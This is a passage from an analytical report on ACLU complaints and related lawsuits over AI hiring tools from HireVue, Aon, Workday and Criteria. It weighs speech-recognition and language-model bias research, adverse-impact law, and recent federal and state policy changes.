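ASR has improved since then, at least for ordinary speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports error rates of 0.8% to 2.5% when 107 people read a passage in a normal voice. When the same people whispered, four of the systems left out 26% to 32% of the words, while the others left out at most 3%. Whispering is not deaf speech, but the result shows that a system that transcribes ordinary voices very well can still do poorly with unusual ones. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes a similar problem with OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribed one man's speech very well but did poorly with that of another man, who has a speech disorder.

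Two recent studies tested speech recognition with deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), Amazon's Alexa made no errors with half of the participants and had an error rate under 10% with another quarter. But Alexa only has to recognise a limited range of commands, and the researchers warn that general transcription still performs poorly on deaf speech. In *EvolveCaptions*, Wu and Jain (2025) had 12 deaf or hard-of-hearing people read scripts to a small version of Whisper. Adapting the software to each person's voice reduced word errors by an average of 30.4% within an hour, but a job candidate who uses a system once has little chance to train it this way.

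These newer studies do not repeat Zhao and colleagues' comparison using the latest commercial services, so it is unclear how much the gap for deaf speakers has narrowed. But D.K.'s claim depends on the software in use in summer 2024, and the older results are probably a better guide to that software.

None of the studies the ACLU cites tested HireVue. An outside auditor, DCI (2023), compared HireVue's scoring results by sex and race, the two categories New York City's law covers. HireVue also cites a study of autistic candidates, but that study tested its games rather than its interviews.

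D.K.'s recording would be better evidence than any of these studies. An investigator could have a person transcribe it, compare that transcript with the automatic one, and have HireVue's software score both. If the person's transcript scored much higher, that would be strong evidence that the software's mistakes had hurt her.

### The race claim

The ACLU also argues that HireVue's technology probably disadvantaged D.K. as an Indigenous woman. Its evidence comes from studies of other products and, mostly, other groups. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that pronunciation caused it, not word choice. In *Uneven success* (2022), Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew found that a Microsoft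 system made more errors with non-white speakers than with white speakers. They attributed 20% of the system's errors to known differences in pronunciation between dialects.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM had an average error rate of 21% for speakers from the Yakama, a Native American people in Washington State, and 15% for white speakers. The gap ranged from two percentage points for IBM to ten for Apple. This is the closest evidence to D.K.'s case, but each group had only four speakers, who read from a word list, and the researchers tested the systems in 2022.

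HireVue reports a much smaller gap for Rev.ai, with error rates of 7% to 10% for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, but gives no rate for Native Americans.

The language model that reads the transcript could add its own bias. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English. One text began "I be so happy" and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The models matched the writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although the researchers never mentioned race.

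One of the models was RoBERTa, which HireVue used as the base for its own. HireVue trained its version on interviews to predict human ratings and designed the scoring to reduce gaps between groups, so its scores may not show the same bias. Hofmann and colleagues also did not test Native American English or deaf speech. On disability, the ACLU cites a 2023 study by Mei and colleagues of language-model bias against 93 stigmatised groups. It is unclear how that bias would affect the scoring of an answer about a late employee, unless D.K. mentioned that she was Deaf.

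The race claim is the weakest part of the complaint. The ACLU says that speakers of Native American English may fare worse with automatic speech recognition, but it does not say that D.K. speaks that dialect. It believes that the people Intuit promoted were not deaf or Indigenous, but offers no records of this. If no software transcribed or scored the interviews, research on biased software cannot support the claim. Even if it did, the ACLU would need scores and promotion rates by race, and Intuit may have had too few Native American applicants to show a pattern.

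The ACLU also alleges that Intuit may have rejected D.K. because of her race or deafness, regardless of the software it used. An investigator would test that by comparing her qualifications and interview with those of the people who got the job.

### The missing captions

The ACLU alleges that Intuit gave D.K. neither CART captioning nor an effective substitute, a claim that does not depend on AI scoring. The claim is mainly against Intuit, because HireVue leaves accommodation decisions to the employer. HireVue could still share the blame if its software lacked the subtitles that Intuit had promised.

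The accounts of the missing subtitles differ slightly. In the complaint, the ACLU says that D.K. had no option to turn on subtitles, but also that only "portions" of the audio lacked them. In an account for the ACLU, D.K. says that subtitles did not cover all the content, and Public Justice says that many questions had none. These accounts could all be true if some of the videos had built-in subtitles and D.K. had no way to add them to the rest.

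Intuit's emails and a copy of the interview as D.K. saw it should settle most of this. An investigator could also play the questions through Chrome to get an idea of the captions she had to read. Intuit might argue that the captions were good enough because D.K. finished the interview and felt confident that she knew the answers, but people can misread a question without realising it.

Poor captions could also explain the feedback. If D.K. misread a question, her answer might have seemed indirect or off topic, and a human reviewer might have told her to be more direct and listen more actively. A reviewer could also have marked her down for her accent. Either explanation could support a disability claim against Intuit even if HireVue is right that its AI played no part. Intuit could reply that managers need to communicate clearly, but it would then have to explain why D.K. fell short after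 her supervisors had praised her communication for years.

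## What have agencies and courts done with the complaints?

No public ruling on any of the ACLU's complaints had turned up by early December 2026. The one related case in federal court is a private lawsuit against Aon and the employer MarketStar.

| Filing | Latest public status |
|---|---|
| EEOC charges against Aon and an unnamed employer, late 2023 | Pending in May 2024; no later announcement found |
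| FTC complaint against Aon, May 2024 | No public action found |
| Complaint against Intuit and HireVue to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC, March 2025 | No public decision found |
| *Jones v. MarketStar and Aon*, December 2025 | Filed in federal court; no ruling found |
| Complaint against Criteria to the California Civil Rights Department, October 2026 | No public action found |

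The agencies may have done more than this, because they conduct most investigations in private. In a July 31, 2026, letter to the FTC, the ACLU (2026) welcomed the agency's action against deceptive AI marketing and recalled that it had asked for an investigation of Aon. The ACLU did not mention any response to that request, though the letter was a good opportunity to mention any public result.

Public Justice announced the Intuit and HireVue complaint on March 19, 2025. No later lawsuit by D.K. has turned up.

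### Jones v. MarketStar and Aon

On December 3, 2025, Dustin Jones sued Aon and MarketStar in the federal court for northern Illinois (No. 1:25-cv-14710). MarketStar is a Utah company that runs sales teams for technology firms. Jones is biracial (Black and white) and has diagnoses that include autism, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder.

Jones may well be the unnamed client in the ACLU's EEOC charges, but no public source confirms it, and no ACLU lawyer signed the lawsuit. Both took ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge, and the ACLU (2024) describes its client as biracial and autistic, like Jones. Jones filed his charge on November 30, 2023, around the same time the ACLU filed its charges, and his lawyers are from Winston Cooks, which also worked with the ACLU.

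The EEOC dismissed Jones's charge without deciding whether the employer broke the law, and sent him a notice of his right to sue. If Jones sued within the 90-day deadline, he received the notice in September 2025 or later. By then the EEOC was turning away from adverse-impact cases, which may explain the dismissal, but Jones's lawyers do not discuss the agency's reasons in the lawsuit.

The lawsuit makes five claims:

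- intentional race discrimination under Title VII
- adverse impact by race and disability
- intentional disability discrimination under the ADA
- unlawful medical examinations and disability-related inquiries before a job offer
- intentional race discrimination under Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era law on contracts

To reach Aon, Jones argues that the company is an agent of employers, an employment agency or an indirect employer.

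Jones wants to represent four groups of applicants. Two cover people who have applied to MarketStar since November 30, 2022: Black applicants who went through its screening, and applicants with a mental health or cognitive condition who had to take an Aon test. The other two extend to people who took Aon's tests for other employers, which could make the case far larger. A judge must approve the groups before Jones can represent them, and the two wider groups will be harder to justify because employers hire for different jobs and set different pass marks.

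The claims of intentional discrimination look difficult to prove. Jones's main evidence is that MarketStar knew, or should have known, about the racial gaps reported in Aon's manuals. But an employer can know that a test has a racial gap without choosing the test because of it.

Jones's own experience also makes it harder to blame the tests. He applied for a sales engineer job on February 7, 2023, and took both tests on February 13. He then interviewed with a recruiter, a sales director and sales engineers. He says the interviews went well, but he heard nothing more after February 27. Those interviews fit poorly with his allegation that MarketStar automatically rejects low scorers, often before anyone reads their résumés. Either he scored well enough to go through or MarketStar did not apply a strict cut-off to him.

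His scores could still have hurt him if the people making the final decision looked at them, but he does not give his scores or any evidence that someone used them. This matters less for the claim about medical examinations, because the ADA limits what employers may ask before an offer, whatever their reason for rejecting someone later.

Jones also misapplies the four-fifths rule, which compares groups' pass rates. His lawyers compare average scores instead, pointing out that Black test-takers' average was less than four-fifths of the highest-scoring group's. A ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. If two groups average 30 and 40 points, the ratio is 75%. Adding 100 points to every score and to the passing score raises the ratio to 93%, although the same people pass.

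The racial gaps in Aon's scores are better evidence. The gridChallenge figure comes from a 2018 sample of only 350 people, but Aon found a similar gap on the game's predecessor, GAME, in a 2016 sample of about 8,000. To show adverse impact at MarketStar, Jones would need the company's pass marks and hiring records, which his lawyers could demand in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side hands over evidence. No ruling in the case or reply from Aon or MarketStar has turned up.

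### Can applicants sue a vendor?

The leading case on this, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in a California federal court in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to screen applicants. After more than 100 rejections, Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because employers had allegedly handed over part of their hiring to its software, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit*. Lin was deciding whether the case could go ahead, and at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The ruling therefore does not show that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

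On June 22, 2026, Lin went further under California law and held that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring. Relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, Lin rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that applicants in other states can also use California's law if they can show that Workday ran the screening from its California headquarters.

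Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claim. She had already provisionally allowed older applicants to pursue that claim as a group, and discovery was under way, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

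The rulings help Jones, but a federal judge in Illinois does not have to follow them. Aon can also argue more convincingly than Workday that its customer made the hiring decision, because Jones met several people at MarketStar before the company turned him down.

### The federal retreat from adverse impact

The ACLU made its first filings under an administration that supported adverse-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump rejected much of this approach in Executive Order 14281. The EEOC later moved to halt its investigations of such claims, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. A former Amazon delivery driver sued the agency for refusing to investigate, but a federal judge dismissed the case in November 2025 (Gurrieri, 2025, *Judge Tosses Worker Suit Over EEOC Disparate Impact Pivot*).

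Workers can still sue on their own, but they lose an investigator with the power to demand an employer's records.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, told the EEOC that its guidelines on adverse impact were unconstitutional. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the guidelines push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid liability. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that throwing out the results was unlawful discrimination.

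The Office concludes that adverse impact should serve only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. It would make three changes to how claims work:

1. Employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Office would presume that aptitude tests are job-related.
2. Workers would have to show that the specific practice they challenge, and not some outside factor, caused the difference between groups.
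3. Workers would have to identify an alternative that has less adverse impact and works equally well for the employer, including on cost.

If courts adopted this view, an employer could defend gridChallenge far more easily. It might only need a plausible argument that a good memory helps in the job, and Aon's apparent lack of studies linking scores to job performance would matter much less. This would weaken the ACLU's claims about race, where its test data are strongest. The opinion concerns Title VII, so it doesn't change the ADA's rules on screen-out, accommodation and disability-related inquiries.

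The Office is right that employers may respond to a racial gap by making decisions based on race, but the New Haven case also shows that courts can already stop them. The Office's presumption about aptitude tests is harder to reconcile with the law. The Supreme Court's *Griggs* decision was about such a test, and Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to require employers to "demonstrate" that a challenged practice is job-related. The Office relies instead on a 2015 Supreme Court decision on housing, which gave defendants more leeway to justify their policies.

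In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues that adverse-impact law tests whether a screening device measures what the job requires and does not demand equal results. She says this protects qualified workers of all backgrounds and matters more when software can reject people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that 14 state attorneys general issued joint guidance in September 2026 reaffirming that adverse-impact claims are valid under state and federal law.

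Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and does not change the statute. The EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which include the four-fifths rule and standards for showing that a test is job-related. The National Law Review reported that the agency had not yet issued a final rule but aimed to complete the withdrawal in November 2026, effective January 2027. Other agencies could keep using the guidelines.

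The FTC has also become less likely to act on the ACLU's complaint. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which an AI company could be deceiving customers if it altered its system's output to comply with state discrimination laws. The ACLU replied that the FTC had no evidence that reasonable customers expect AI systems to break those laws. In the same proposal, however, the FTC reaffirmed that it acts against false claims about how well AI products work. The ACLU's charge that Aon falsely advertised "no adverse impact" concerns such a claim, even if the FTC now has little interest in adverse impact itself.

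### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination, SB 24-205, in 2024. It would have required companies that develop or use AI for hiring to assess its impact, make disclosures and reduce the risk of discrimination. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to *DOJ Intervenes in xAI Lawsuit to Block Colorado's AI Discrimination Law*. The department argued that the law would force companies to adjust results by demographic group.

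Colorado has since revised its rules in SB 26-189, so the 2024 law is no longer a reliable guide to employers' duties. The changes should make little difference to D.K., because her interview took place in 2024, two years before the original law was due to take effect, and her state claim rests on Colorado's older Anti-Discrimination Act.

California applies its general employment discrimination law, the Fair Employment and Housing Act, to automated hiring. Regulations that took effect in October 2025 require employers to keep records from these tools for four years. Under the same regulations, a test, puzzle or game likely to elicit information about a disability may count as a medical inquiry. A California bill, SB 947, would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, but it does not cover hiring. Mills reported at the end of September 2026 that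 the bill still needed the governor's signature.

### The complaint against Criteria

The ACLU's newest complaint focuses on Emotify, a test that Criteria says measures how well people perceive, understand and manage emotions. Candidates match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions.

The ACLU argues that this closely resembles tests clinicians use to diagnose autism and related conditions. So a candidate's answers may reveal a disability, even if the employer only wants to know about "emotional intelligence". California law, like the ADA, bars such inquiries before a conditional job offer.

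This argument is stronger against Emotify than against ADEPT-15. Aon's questionnaire asks people to describe themselves, while Emotify has them perform a task much like one a clinician might set. The California regulations also help the ACLU because they expressly mention tests and games.

Criteria could argue that Emotify measures a skill, and that many people who are not autistic also read faces badly. Employers may ask before making an offer whether an applicant can do the work, so this defence would be more plausible for counselling than for bookkeeping. Even then, the employer would have to explain why it needed a test so similar to a clinical one. No public reply from Criteria has been found.

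The ACLU also says that Emotify may screen out qualified autistic people. To assess this claim, the department would need to compare autistic candidates' scores with other people's and find out how employers use the scores. The ACLU gave no such figures when it announced the complaint.

The complaint also covers Criteria's cognitive and personality tests, and its AI tools for video interviews and for monitoring candidates during tests. The ACLU says the AI tools can work less well for disabled applicants, people with accents, and Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers. If Criteria runs any of its screening from California, the June ruling against Workday could help rejected applicants in other states sue Criteria under California law.
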